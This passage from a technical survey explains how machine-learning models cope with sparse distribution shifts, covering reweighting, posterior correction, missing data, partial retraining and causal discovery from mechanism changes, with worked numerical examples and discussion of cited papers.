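*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) applies Shapley values to individual features without target labels. It estimates the missing labels by transport, which pairs source examples with target examples and carries the labels over. It then calculates how much each feature's shift contributes to the estimated change in performance. The estimate is close to the truth if the shift approximately preserves labels, which is a demanding condition. If every source example counts equally in the pairing, the share of positive labels can't change, so the method would miss the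 rise in positive COVID-19 tests from 40 to 65 percent. A second version measures how each feature's shift affects the model's confidence. It needs no estimated labels, but a model can remain confident while its accuracy falls.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) presents SGShift, a method for identifying which features are involved when the relation between features and label changes. It assumes that only a few are. In simulations built on real data, one version found more than half of the features involved from 100 samples and more than 85 percent from 500. Its ability to rank changed features above unchanged ones fell only slightly when the model that generated the data was of a different type from the one under study. The method also still worked in simulations of dense shifts, where its sparsity assumption was false, and didn't assign the whole change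 to a handful of features.

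## Adapting a model to a sparse shift

How to adapt a model depends on what the shift changed. In the shop, only the mix of regions changed. A model that already gave accurate return probabilities for each kind of customer still does, so it doesn't need adapting. If a column arrives corrupted or empty, the model has to use a substitute or predict without it. If northern customers start to return at a different rate, the model's probabilities for those customers are wrong, and the analyst must correct the probabilities or refit the model.

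Unlabelled data often can't distinguish a real change in the inputs from an error in recording them. More northern customers in a shop's records could mean that the shop has grown in the north, or that a software error has miscoded the region. Reweighting the training data suits growth in the north, but after a software error it would fit the model to an increase in northern customers that didn't happen.

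### Reweighting and the effective sample size

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each source example by the density ratio and retrain. Weighting helps only if the model can't fit the true relation everywhere. Suppose y = x² and the model is a straight line. If x has a standard normal distribution in the source, the best line is flat. If the mean of x moves to 2 in the target, the best line there has a slope of 4, and weighting brings the retrained line closer to it. A model that could represent the curve would need no weights, provided the source had enough examples around 2.

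Weights also make the data less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with about the same sampling error:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb E_p[w^2]}$$

In the shop example, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36. The effective sample size of 10,000 source customers is therefore 10,000 / 1.36, or about 7,350.

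The loss can be much larger with continuous features. Suppose the features are independent and normal with variance 1, and their means shift from zero to δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). The density ratio is exp(δ·x − ‖δ‖²/2), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, so

$$\mathbb E_p[w^2]=e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\mathbb E_p\big[e^{2\delta\cdot x}\big]=e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,e^{2\lVert\delta\rVert^2}=e^{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

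| Shift | Squared length | Effective examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature moves by 1 | 1 | 3,679 |
| Ten features move by 0.316 each | 1 | 3,679 |
| One feature moves by 2 | 4 | 183 |
| Ten features move by 1 each | 10 | 0.45 |

A real sample always has an effective size of at least 1, so the 0.45 in the last row means that the approximation no longer holds and a few examples have nearly all the weight.

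The table also shows that this variance depends only on the length of the shift, not on how many features moved. One feature that moves by 1 raises it as much as ten that each move by 0.316. Sparsity helps because it leaves less to estimate. With 200 rows each from source and target, the estimated difference in a feature's mean has a variance of 2/200 = 0.01. Estimating the shift in 100 features therefore adds about 1 to the squared length of the estimated shift, while estimating it in one feature adds only 0.01. Even if nothing had shifted, using the weights estimated from all 100 features would reduce the effective sample size by nearly two-thirds.

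The same simplification is possible when the shift lies along a few directions that don't match the original columns. Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues developed methods that search for a low-dimensional subspace containing the difference between source and target, and estimate the density ratio only within that subspace.

If the chosen features or directions miss part of the shift, the weights don't correct that part. In the shop, reweighting by payment method raised the northern share to 65 percent instead of 80. Including extra features adds noise to an estimated ratio, but it does no harm if the analyst knows the true ratio, which doesn't depend on them.

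### Correcting the predicted probabilities

If the label's relation to the shifted features changed, the analyst can sometimes correct the model's output without retraining. Tasche derives the formula for sparse joint shift. By Bayes' rule, the target probability of a label is proportional to

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;q(y\mid x_S)\;q(x_R\mid x_S,y)$$

Under sparse joint shift, the last factor is the same in the source, where Bayes' rule gives

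$$p(x_R\mid x_S,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x_R\mid x_S)}{p(y\mid x_S)}$$

Substituting this, and dropping p(x_R | x_S) because it is the same for every label, gives the posterior correction formula:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{q(y\mid x_S)}{p(y\mid x_S)}\,p(y\mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_{y'}\dfrac{q(y'\mid x_S)}{p(y'\mid x_S)}\,p(y'\mid x)}$$

The earlier correction of a patient's illness probability by age group used this formula. The formula needs the source model's probabilities and, for each group defined by x_S, the label frequencies before and after the shift.

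Take the example with two binary features in which x₁ shifts together with the label. Among examples with x₁ = 1, the share of positives rises from 12.5 percent in the source to 60 percent in the target. For an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, an accurate source model gives a 22.2 percent probability of a positive label. The factor for a positive label is 0.60/0.125 = 4.8, and the factor for a negative one is 0.40/0.875 ≈ 0.457. The corrected probability is

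$$\frac{4.8\times0.222}{4.8\times0.222+0.457\times0.778}\approx0.75$$

so the prediction changes from negative to positive.

Correcting for the wrong feature can make a prediction worse. In this example, the unlabelled data are equally consistent with a shift in x₂, under which one-third of the target labels would be positive at every value of x₂. Among examples with x₂ = 0, the share of positives would then have fallen from two-thirds to one-third. The correction factors become 0.5 for positives and 2 for negatives, which moves the predicted probability from 22.2 percent to 6.7 percent, further from the true value.

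A shift set that is too large is safer in principle, because the formula remains valid for every larger set. But the analyst then needs the label frequency for each combination of a larger number of features. If S contains every feature, those frequencies are the same probabilities that the formula was meant to compute.

The target frequencies can come from SEES or a small labelled sample. With 100 labelled target examples in the group with x₁ = 1, the estimate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. An estimate of 55 percent would give a corrected probability of 71 percent instead of 75, and an estimate of 65 percent would give 79.

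When the label frequencies within each group stay the same, all the factors equal 1 and the correction changes nothing. Tasche gives a numerical example of this case, but it contains a mistake. The share of positives stays at 60 percent where x₁ = 1 but rises from 40 to 60 percent where x₁ = 0, so the predictions for the x₁ = 0 group need correcting.

### Columns that are missing or under-recorded

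The simplest response to a broken column is to delete it and retrain the model. In the earlier example with two correlated features, this removed nearly two-thirds of the error. But if the wrong column is deleted, the model loses good information and still uses the bad values. DataFix tries to restore the broken column instead of deleting it.

Missing values are harder to handle when they look like real ones. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider that had recorded a vaccination for only 40.5 percent of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19. Public data put the region's true vaccination rate between 75.7 and 90.3 percent. Many patients had probably received the vaccine at pharmacies or other sites that didn't report it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump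 even though the patients' health had not changed.

Zhou and colleagues call this a missingness shift. Values go missing in a different way, but the joint distribution of the complete features and the label stays the same. If the records show which values are missing, the analyst can add that information as extra features. The change is then an ordinary covariate shift, as long as values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on features that are always present. But if 0 can mean either "not vaccinated" or "unknown", its meaning changes with the recording rate, and the shift is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

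An unadapted model can then do worse than one that ignores the features altogether. Suppose x₁, u and e are independent standard normal variables, with

$$x_2=-3x_1+u,\qquad y=3x_1+x_2+e=u+e$$

The best source model predicts 3x₁ + x₂ and has a mean squared error of 1. If x₁ is recorded as 0 for everyone in the target, the same model predicts x₂ alone. Its error is then 3x₁ + e, where x₁ is the true value, and its mean squared error is 10, compared with 2 for always predicting the average of y. The best linear model for the target predicts 0.1x₂ and has a mean squared error of 1.9. Zhou and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that an unadapted model can do arbitrarily worse than always predicting the average.

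Their remedy assumes that each column loses values at random at its own constant rate. The data don't reveal that rate, because a recorded vaccination rate of 25 percent could mean complete records of a 25 percent rate or half-complete records of a 50 percent rate. But nonzero values are always real, so comparing how often they occur shows how the recording changed:

$$1-r_j=\frac{\Pr_q(x_j\neq0)}{\Pr_p(x_j\neq0)}$$

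If a column is nonzero in 40 percent of source rows and 30 percent of target rows, r is 0.25. The analyst can replace a random quarter of that column's source values with zeros and retrain any kind of model on the result. This reproduces the target distribution as long as no column has become more complete, since the analyst can't restore values missing from the source.

For linear models, Zhou and colleagues also derive a formula that works in both directions:

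$$\beta=\mathbb E_q[xx^\top]^{-1}\big((1-r)\odot\mathbb E_p[xy]\big)$$

Here x is the column of recorded features and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The average of xⱼy shrinks by the factor 1 − rⱼ because rows where the value is missing contribute nothing. (The printed formula has r in place of 1 − r. That must be a misprint, since it would set every coefficient to zero when the recording rates hadn't changed.)

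One set of tests used the features of a bank's customers, generated labels from the complete features with a linear rule, and removed values at different rates in source and target. The unadjusted linear model had a mean squared error equal to 48.0 percent of the label's variance. The formula reduced this to 44.2 percent, close to the 43.3 percent for a model trained on labelled target data. Treating every zero as missing and filling it in raised the error to 59.2 percent. Two small simulations show far larger gains, but these are hard to trust because the reported errors are as low as about a fifth of the label's variance, while random noise alone makes up at least 80 percent of that variance in the stated setup.

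The adjustments failed when used to predict death within 48 hours from real records at two hospitals. The table gives each model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Linear model | Second hospital to first | First hospital to second |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Random deletion | 0.555 | 0.511 |
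| Trained on the target hospital's labels | 0.713 | 0.601 |

Zhou and colleagues note that the hospitals probably differed in more than their record-keeping, and that doctors may skip a test because of a patient's condition. The method treats every change in the frequency of nonzero values as a change in recording. If a drug really becomes rarer, the adjustment deletes accurate source values as if the drop were due to missing records.

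### Refitting with a few target labels

A small labelled target sample lets the analyst refit the model, but it may be too small to train one from scratch. Pooling it with the source gives more data but pulls the coefficients towards their old values. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, combine the two approaches. They assume that the target coefficients β and the source coefficients w are close, and measure the gap by

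$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j-w_j|$$

where p is the number of features. Their method uses the lasso, which is linear regression with the L1 penalty from the census experiment, and has two steps:

1. Fit a lasso to the source and target examples together, which gives coefficients ŵ.
2. Using only the n₀ target examples, estimate a correction δ̂ to those coefficients, with an L1 penalty on the correction. The final coefficients are ŵ + δ̂.

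The penalty on the correction keeps most of the old coefficients unless the target labels give clear evidence against them. If s of the target coefficients are nonzero and there are n source examples, the squared error of the estimated coefficients is on the order of

$$\frac{s\log p}{n+n_0}+\min\left\{\frac{s\log p}{n_0},\;h\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n_0}},\;h^2\right\}$$

Li and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For the proof, they assume normally distributed features with the same covariance in every dataset, though they later relax the equal-covariance requirement.

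Suppose there are 1,000 features, 20 nonzero coefficients, 10,000 source examples and 100 target examples. With the target data alone, the rate is 20 × 6.9/100 ≈ 1.4. If h is 0.5, adding the source data reduces the rate to about 0.014 + 0.13, roughly a tenth as much. The constants are unknown, so only the comparison is meaningful.

The total h can be 0.5 if one coefficient changes by 0.5 or if 50 change by 0.01 each, so this guarantee also covers some dense changes. A strictly sparse change should be easier to correct. By the usual lasso rate, estimating a correction with k nonzero entries adds an error of about k log p/n₀, which is 0.07 for a single changed coefficient.

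An analyst with several source datasets may not know which resemble the target. The full method, Trans-Lasso, ranks the datasets by an estimate of how much each differs from the target. It fits one model with no source data, one with the most similar dataset, one with the two most similar, and so on, then combines these models using held-out target examples. The candidates always include the model fitted to target data alone, so misleading source data can add only a small error from searching over the candidates. With ten source datasets and 100 target examples, that error is on the order of (log 10)/100 ≈ 0.02.

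The analyst doesn't have to name the shifted features, because the penalty selects which coefficients to correct. If two features are nearly identical, it may correct the wrong coefficient. Predictions remain accurate while the two features agree but fail if the features later diverge.

A shift in only a few inputs can change many of a model's best coefficients. In the missing-data example, only x₁ changed, but the best coefficient for x₂ also fell from 1 to 0.1. If 100 other features were correlated with x₁, all of their coefficients might need to change.

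### Retraining part of a neural network

In a neural network, a change in one input can require changes to many parameters. Suppose the first layer has 500 units and each has its own weight for a person's height. If the records switch from centimetres to metres, all 500 weights must grow by a factor of 100. But these weights are all in the first layer, so the analyst could retrain that layer and freeze the rest.

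*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies this idea to image classifiers. It tests nine shifts in real datasets. For each shift, it retrains one block of layers at a time on target data, with the others frozen, and compares the result with retraining the whole network. Retraining a single block could give higher accuracy than retraining everything, and the best block depended on the shift. The first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for changes in the relation between features and labels. Waterbirds is in the last group, although the background it varies is part of the input. The best layer to retrain therefore depends on both where the data changed and what the network must learn differently.

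Retraining the wrong layer may achieve nothing. Suppose a first-layer unit takes height in centimetres and outputs the amount above 160, or 0 for anyone shorter. After the switch to metres, it outputs 0 for everyone. If every unit that uses height behaves like this, no change to the last layer can recover the information about height.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) argues that retraining only the last layer is enough to correct a network that has relied on a misleading cue. The method, deep feature reweighting, uses a small labelled dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the class. It matched or exceeded the best methods of the time on popular benchmarks. Retraining the last layer of large ImageNet models for a few minutes on one graphics processor also reduced their reliance on background and texture.

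In the earlier waterbird calculation, refitting the last layer on photos with random scenes would lower the scene's weight from 2.9 to zero and leave the shape's weight at 2.2. Accuracy on photos with random scenes would rise from 50 to 90 percent. But if the scenes in deployment still matched the birds as often as before, accuracy would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

Retraining the last layer works only if that layer still receives the right features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-affected group, but that the model is still susceptible to misleading cues. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes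 before the last layer. They train the new classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significantly higher accuracy for the worst-affected groups on several standard benchmarks.

### Removing variation that doesn't matter

Factories that inspect products by camera rarely have labelled defects from a new batch, but they can usually find a few products known to be good. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses two to eight images of such products to adapt an anomaly detector, which learns what normal products look like and flags those that differ. A fixed neural network extracts features from each image, and SPARC corrects them before they reach the detector, without retraining anything.

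The network divides each image into a grid of cells and describes each cell by a vector of features, f. For each cell, SPARC calculates the mean vector μ of the k good images and finds the directions in which those images differ from one another. There are at most k − 1 such directions. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span them, the corrected features are

$$f_{\text{corrected}}=f-VV^\top(f-\mu)$$

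This sets every image to the mean along those directions and leaves all other directions unchanged. Detectors that compare new images with stored training images must apply the same correction to the stored images.

Suppose a cell has two features, brightness and roughness, and two good products have the values (3, 1) and (5, 1). They differ only in brightness, so SPARC resets brightness to 4 in every image. A good product under a strong lamp changes from (9, 1) to (4, 1) and looks normal. A scratched product under the same lamp changes from (9, 4) to (4, 4), so the scratch is still visible. But a burn that only darkens the surface changes from (0, 1) to (4, 1) and disappears. SPARC treats any difference among the good images as irrelevant, and checking whether that is true requires examples of defects.

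Han and colleagues tested SPARC with eight good images per product category. The MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S datasets contain deliberate changes in conditions such as lighting and viewpoint, while VisA does not. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, multiplied by 100, before and after the correction.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 → 83.6 | 64.1 → 66.3 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
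| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 → 82.0 | 71.7 → 73.5 | 95.3 → 93.7 |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 → 85.8 | 73.6 → 88.1 | 98.1 → 98.2 |

The correction raised scores on the two shifted datasets by an average of 13.8 points across the seven detectors whose image scores it can affect. Access to the eight images doesn't explain most of this gain, because in a comparison on three detectors, SPARC gained 12.9 points, while methods that used the same images to adjust overall feature statistics changed the score by between −0.5 and +1.8. However, one of those methods was slightly better than SPARC at locating the defect within the image.

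The gains were smaller, but still positive for most detectors, when the test images showed different physical scenes from the good images. Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight good images with images of defective products, which makes SPARC remove signs of real defects. Detection still improved on average with up to three defective images among the eight, but the ability to locate defects declined sooner. SPARC also needs aligned images because it corrects each cell separately.

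### Choosing sensors before deployment

Some choices are hard to reverse after deployment. A manufacturer that ships a device without a humidity sensor can't add one later for customers in damp climates. In *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) look for sensors that the manufacturer can leave out without harming any customer whose conditions fall within a specified range.

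They assume that each customer refits a linear model with an L1 penalty, using the manufacturer's data reweighted to match local conditions. The allowed weights lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ and add up to the number of rows. Different weights can lead the penalty to keep different features, so a device that is safe for every customer needs every feature that at least one allowed weighting would select.

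Checking infinitely many weightings one by one is impossible, so Hanada and colleagues use a condition from optimisation theory. For row i, let αᵢ be the rate at which the loss would fall if the model's prediction increased. Feature j has a coefficient of zero in the refitted model if

$$\left|\sum_{i}w_i\,\alpha_i\,x_{ij}\right|<\lambda$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the sum for a sensor that helps only on cold days is 0.8λ in the manufacturer's data. If cold days can have a weight of up to 1.2, the sum rises to at most 0.96λ and the sensor stays unused. With a weight of 1.5, it reaches 1.2λ and the customer needs the sensor. The values of αᵢ also change when the model is refitted, so the method calculates an upper limit on the sum that allows for this, and removes a feature only if the limit is below λ.

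The method can therefore keep an unneeded sensor, but it never removes one that some allowed weighting would select. Hanada and colleagues tested it on 16 datasets, and it removed more features when the penalty was strong and the range of weights was narrow. They reported the share of features removed rather than model accuracy because the method guarantees that removing those features won't change the refitted model.

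The shifts in these tests were extremely small. The largest setting allowed the weights to differ from 1 by a total of 1 across the entire dataset. This limits the average change per weight to about 0.012 percent in a dataset with 8,192 rows, and to 1.6 percent in the smallest dataset, which has 62 rows. By comparison, the shop's move from 50 to 80 percent northern customers changes every weight by 60 percent. The tests therefore don't show whether the method could remove many sensors while protecting against a shift of that size.

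The guarantee also holds only within the chosen range. If a customer's conditions fall outside it, or if the relation between the sensors and the label changes, the device may lack a sensor that the customer's model needs.

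## Sparse changes in causal mechanisms

When a lamp in a factory dims, nearly every pixel in every photo taken there changes, so the shift is dense in the features. It is still sparse in the causal mechanisms, because only the lighting has changed.

### One change, counted in two ways

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no cycles. Let PAⱼ stand for the direct causes of xⱼ. If no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

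$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}p(x_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j)$$

This is the causal factorisation. The same distribution has many other factorisations, but their terms don't correspond to mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but the temperature at a given altitude should be about the same in both, because altitude affects temperature through the same physics. The distribution of temperature given altitude therefore carries over between the countries, while the distribution of altitude given temperature does not.

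Schölkopf and colleagues also state the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in a distribution usually alters only some of the mechanisms. We can illustrate this by adding a third variable to the shop example. Suppose region affects payment method, and payment method affects whether a customer asks for an emailed receipt, which 70 percent of card payers and 10 percent of other customers do. The northern share again rises from 50 to 80 percent. The table compares the causal factorisation with one that runs in the opposite direction, from receipts to payment to region.

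| Factorisation | Term | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Northern customers | 50% | 80% |
| Causal | Card payments, north / south | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% |
| Causal | Emailed receipts, card / other | 70% / 10% | 70% / 10% |
| Reversed | Emailed receipts | 43% | 56% |
| Reversed | Card payments, with / without emailed receipt | 90% / 29% | 96% / 51% |
| Reversed | Northern customers, card / other | 82% / 11% | 95% / 33% |

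The shift changes one term in the causal factorisation and all three in the reversed one. Both factorisations describe the source and target data perfectly, so this difference appears only when we compare the source with the target.

A change in one mechanism isn't always a change in one feature. If only the mechanism of xⱼ changes, all the other terms cancel in the density ratio:

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{q(x_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j)}{p(x_j\mid \mathrm{PA}_j)}$$

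The ratio can depend on xⱼ and all of its direct causes. If xⱼ has 20 direct causes, a single changed mechanism can produce a shift set of 21 features.

The argument for the hypothesis starts from the idea that mechanisms are independent, so altering one doesn't alter the others. But independence doesn't limit how many mechanisms change at once. If each of 20 mechanisms has an independent one-in-two chance of changing, ten will change on average. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, add that we can expect few changes when a shift results from someone's actions, because a person or robot can rarely influence many variables at a time.

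### Telling cause from effect

Data from a single population often fit several causal graphs equally well. In the shop example, region and receipts are independent once payment is known. This holds if region affects payment and payment affects receipts, if the chain is reversed, or if payment affects both region and receipts. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class.

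Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use shifts to choose among such graphs. They assume data from several environments, such as different years, countries or experimental conditions. Their Mechanism Shift Score works as follows:

1. Find the equivalence class from the independences in the data.
2. For each graph G in the class, list the conditional distribution of every variable given its direct causes in G.
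3. For each pair of environments, test which of these conditional distributions differ.
4. Add up the differences, and choose the graph with the lowest total.

In symbols, with e and e′ standing for two environments, the score is

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\;\sum_{e<e'}\mathbb 1\!\left[p^{e}(x_j\mid \mathrm{PA}^G_j)\neq p^{e'}(x_j\mid \mathrm{PA}^G_j)\right]$$

For two environments, the three candidate graphs for the shop have these scores:

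| What changed | True chain | Fork from payment | Reversed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of regions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Payment given region | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Receipts given payment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The true graph never has a higher score than another graph, because if a variable's mechanism has changed, its distribution differs between environments no matter which other variables we condition on. But the true graph can tie with another, as it does in the third row, and if every mechanism changes, all the graphs have the same score.

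Perry and colleagues prove that ties disappear with enough environments. They assume that the graph is the same everywhere, that mechanisms change independently of one another, and that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones unless it is constant within each environment. They also assume faithfulness, which means that no effects cancel exactly and create an independence that the graph doesn't imply. In the simple case where each mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments, with M graphs in the class and n environments, their bound becomes

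$$\Pr[\text{the true graph alone has the lowest score}]\;\ge\;1-M\big(1-\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

For the three shop graphs and ρ = 0.5, the bound reaches 95 percent with 30 environments. It takes 88 environments when ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. The guarantee is therefore strongest when about half of the mechanisms change, and rare changes weaken it as much as very common ones. This theory uses "sparse" more loosely than usual, since its formal assumption requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one doesn't.

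Comparing environments in pairs matters because every mechanism is likely to change at least once over many environments, and an analyst who pools all the data would then conclude that everything shifts. In simulations with six variables and error-free tests, the Mechanism Shift Score recovered the whole graph when there were enough environments, while a standard method applied to the pooled data identified the graph only up to its equivalence class. With real tests on 500 rows per environment, tests that allow for nonlinear relations did well on the nonlinear simulated data, and a test based on linear correlation did noticeably worse.

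Perry and colleagues also tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins in cells under 9 experimental conditions. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows pointed the same way as in the network biologists generally accept. The exceptions involved proteins that may affect each other in a loop, which a graph without cycles can't represent. The search started from the accepted network's equivalence class, so it already had the right connections and the experiment tested only the arrows' directions.

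For two variables, *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is enough for one of the two mechanisms to vary across environments, again assuming faithfulness. An earlier theorem required both to vary.

Bengio and colleagues had already used shifts to find causal direction, but they measured how fast a model adapts instead of counting changes. Suppose A causes B, each variable has N possible values, and only the distribution of A changes. A model that stores p(A) and p(B | A) has to relearn only p(A), which has N − 1 free parameters. A model that stores p(B) and p(A | B) has to relearn both, which together have N² − 1 free parameters. With N = 10, the first model has to relearn 9 parameters and the second 99.

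They simulated this case 10,000 times. The model with the correct direction adapted faster, and its advantage was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With more data, the two models performed equally well, so the method works best with many small samples from different shifts. The advantage also depends on which mechanism changed. If p(B | A) changes instead, the correct model has to relearn 90 parameters and the incorrect one 99, a much smaller difference.

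### Features whose link to the label stays fixed

Someone who only wants to predict a label may not need the whole causal graph. Invariant causal prediction is a method for finding the label's direct causes, assuming that the label's mechanism is the same in every environment. For each possible set of features, the analyst tests whether the label's distribution given those features is the same in every environment. The analyst then selects the features that belong to every set that passes. Under the assumption, the full set of direct causes must pass, so every selected feature is a direct cause, barring testing errors.

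Suppose x causes the label y, and y causes z:

$$y=x+e,\qquad z=cy+u$$

where x, e and u are independent standard normal variables and c is 1 in the source. The result depends on which mechanism differs between environments:

| What differs | Sets that pass | Reported features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of x | {x} and {x, z} | x |
| The value of c | The empty set and {x} | None |
| Both | {x} | x |
| The relation of y to x | None | None |

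In the second row, the distribution of y is the same in every environment, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the method identifies no causes. Whether it can find a cause depends on which variables shift.

Using only direct causes protects a model against a shift in any mechanism except the label's own. In this example, the best source model using both features predicts 0.5x + 0.5z and has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for a model using x alone. If c changes to −1, the error of the two-feature model rises to 3.5, while that of the x-only model stays at 1. If c stays fixed, dropping z only reduces accuracy, the same trade-off as in Nastl and Hardt's simulations.

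Applying the method to each variable in turn can't recover a whole graph. As Perry and colleagues point out, that would assume every variable's mechanism is fixed, leaving no shifts to learn from.

### Recovering hidden factors

In photos and gene measurements, the variables whose mechanisms change are usually not measured directly. Each photo x is a function f of hidden factors z, such as the positions of objects. If f can be any nonlinear function, ordinary data can't determine the factors, because many sets of factors could have produced the same photos.

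Sparse shifts can narrow the choice of factors. Suppose there are two independent standard normal factors and two actions, each of which adds 2 to a different factor. As before, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes a sparse shift look dense. Each action then changes both new factors, so there are four changes in total instead of two. A penalty on the number of changes therefore favours the original factors.

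The penalty can also favour the wrong factors. If the only available action adds 2 to both factors, the rotated description has fewer changes, because only one of its factors moves, by 2.83.

In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) work out when such a penalty succeeds. Their model learns the factors and a graph of which actions and past factors affect each one, while limiting the number of arrows in the graph. Training doesn't require information about which factors an action targets. The theorems assume that f is smooth and invertible, that factors at the same moment don't directly affect each other, and that the actions or past factors have sufficiently varied effects.

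Under these conditions, the method recovers the factors, but some may remain mixed together, such as two factors that every action changes together, as in the last example. Complete recovery, up to the factors' order and scale, needs a further condition on the graph. The original version, *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, required that condition from the start and also assumed a particular family of probability distributions. The experiments in the newer version use synthetic data.

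*Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) proposes a way to find which hidden mechanisms changed without recovering the whole hidden graph. The method assumes that all the relations are linear.

### Perturbed cells and moving objects

Biologists can switch off a chosen gene in a cell and measure the activity of thousands of others. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, treat each such perturbation as an action that affects a few hidden biological processes. Their model, sVAE+, is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each cell's measurements into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the measurements from them. Under perturbation a, the activity of process i follows

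$$z_i\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal N(\mu_i^a,1) & \text{if } a \text{ affects process } i\\ \mathcal N(0,1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model's prior gives each perturbation an average probability of 1/(K + 1) of affecting a given process, where K is the number of perturbations. With 100 perturbations, this is about 1 percent, so the data must provide evidence for every effect. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses a similar prior for differences between groups in social surveys.

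Lopez and colleagues first simulated cells with 15 hidden processes and 100 perturbations. They measured the average correlation between true and recovered processes, where 1 would be perfect. An ordinary VAE scored 0.46. Using the perturbation labels without a sparsity penalty (iVAE) made almost no difference, with a score of 0.47. Lachapelle and colleagues' original method (sVAE), which adds the penalty, scored 0.72, but with a standard deviation of 0.14 over five runs, so recovery was unreliable. sVAE+ scored higher than sVAE.

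The true processes in real cells are unknown, so the researchers instead tested how well each model fitted cells with perturbations left out of training. They adjusted only the part of the model that describes the new perturbation's effect on the hidden processes. The table shows the losses (lower is better) on a dataset of about 105,000 cells.

| Model | New cells, familiar perturbations | Held-out perturbations |
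|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 717.00 | 776.26 |
| iVAE (no sparsity penalty) | 715.69 | 777.87 |
| sVAE | 715.66 | 776.02 |
| sVAE+ | 716.30 | 775.33 |

The sparse models did best on held-out perturbations, though sVAE+ lowered the loss by only about 0.1 percent compared with an ordinary VAE, which is still several times the variation between runs. In a second dataset, Lopez and colleagues held out whole biological pathways, and sVAE+ did best in most cases.

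Images of several objects can violate the requirement that f be invertible. If two identical balls swap places, the hidden list of positions changes but the image does not, so the order of the list can't be recovered from the image. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) solves this by separating the image into objects and applying the same encoder to each. The method trains on pairs of images that differ in one property of one object, and matches the objects across the two images to find the one that changed.

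Their theorem assumes that each object occupies its own pixels and that all objects have the same kinds of properties. With k objects, the method needs 1/k as many kinds of perturbation as an encoder that treats the scene as a single list of properties. For four objects with five properties each, that means 5 instead of 20. On synthetic images with four flat shapes, it recovered the positions with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary image network. When the task included colour, size and rotation as well as position, the scores were 0.94 and 0.27. The scenes had plain backgrounds and at most four objects.

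### Adapting a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will change from one moment to the next. If someone alters the friction of one object, most of what the model has learned should still apply. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) presents a world model designed to take advantage of this.

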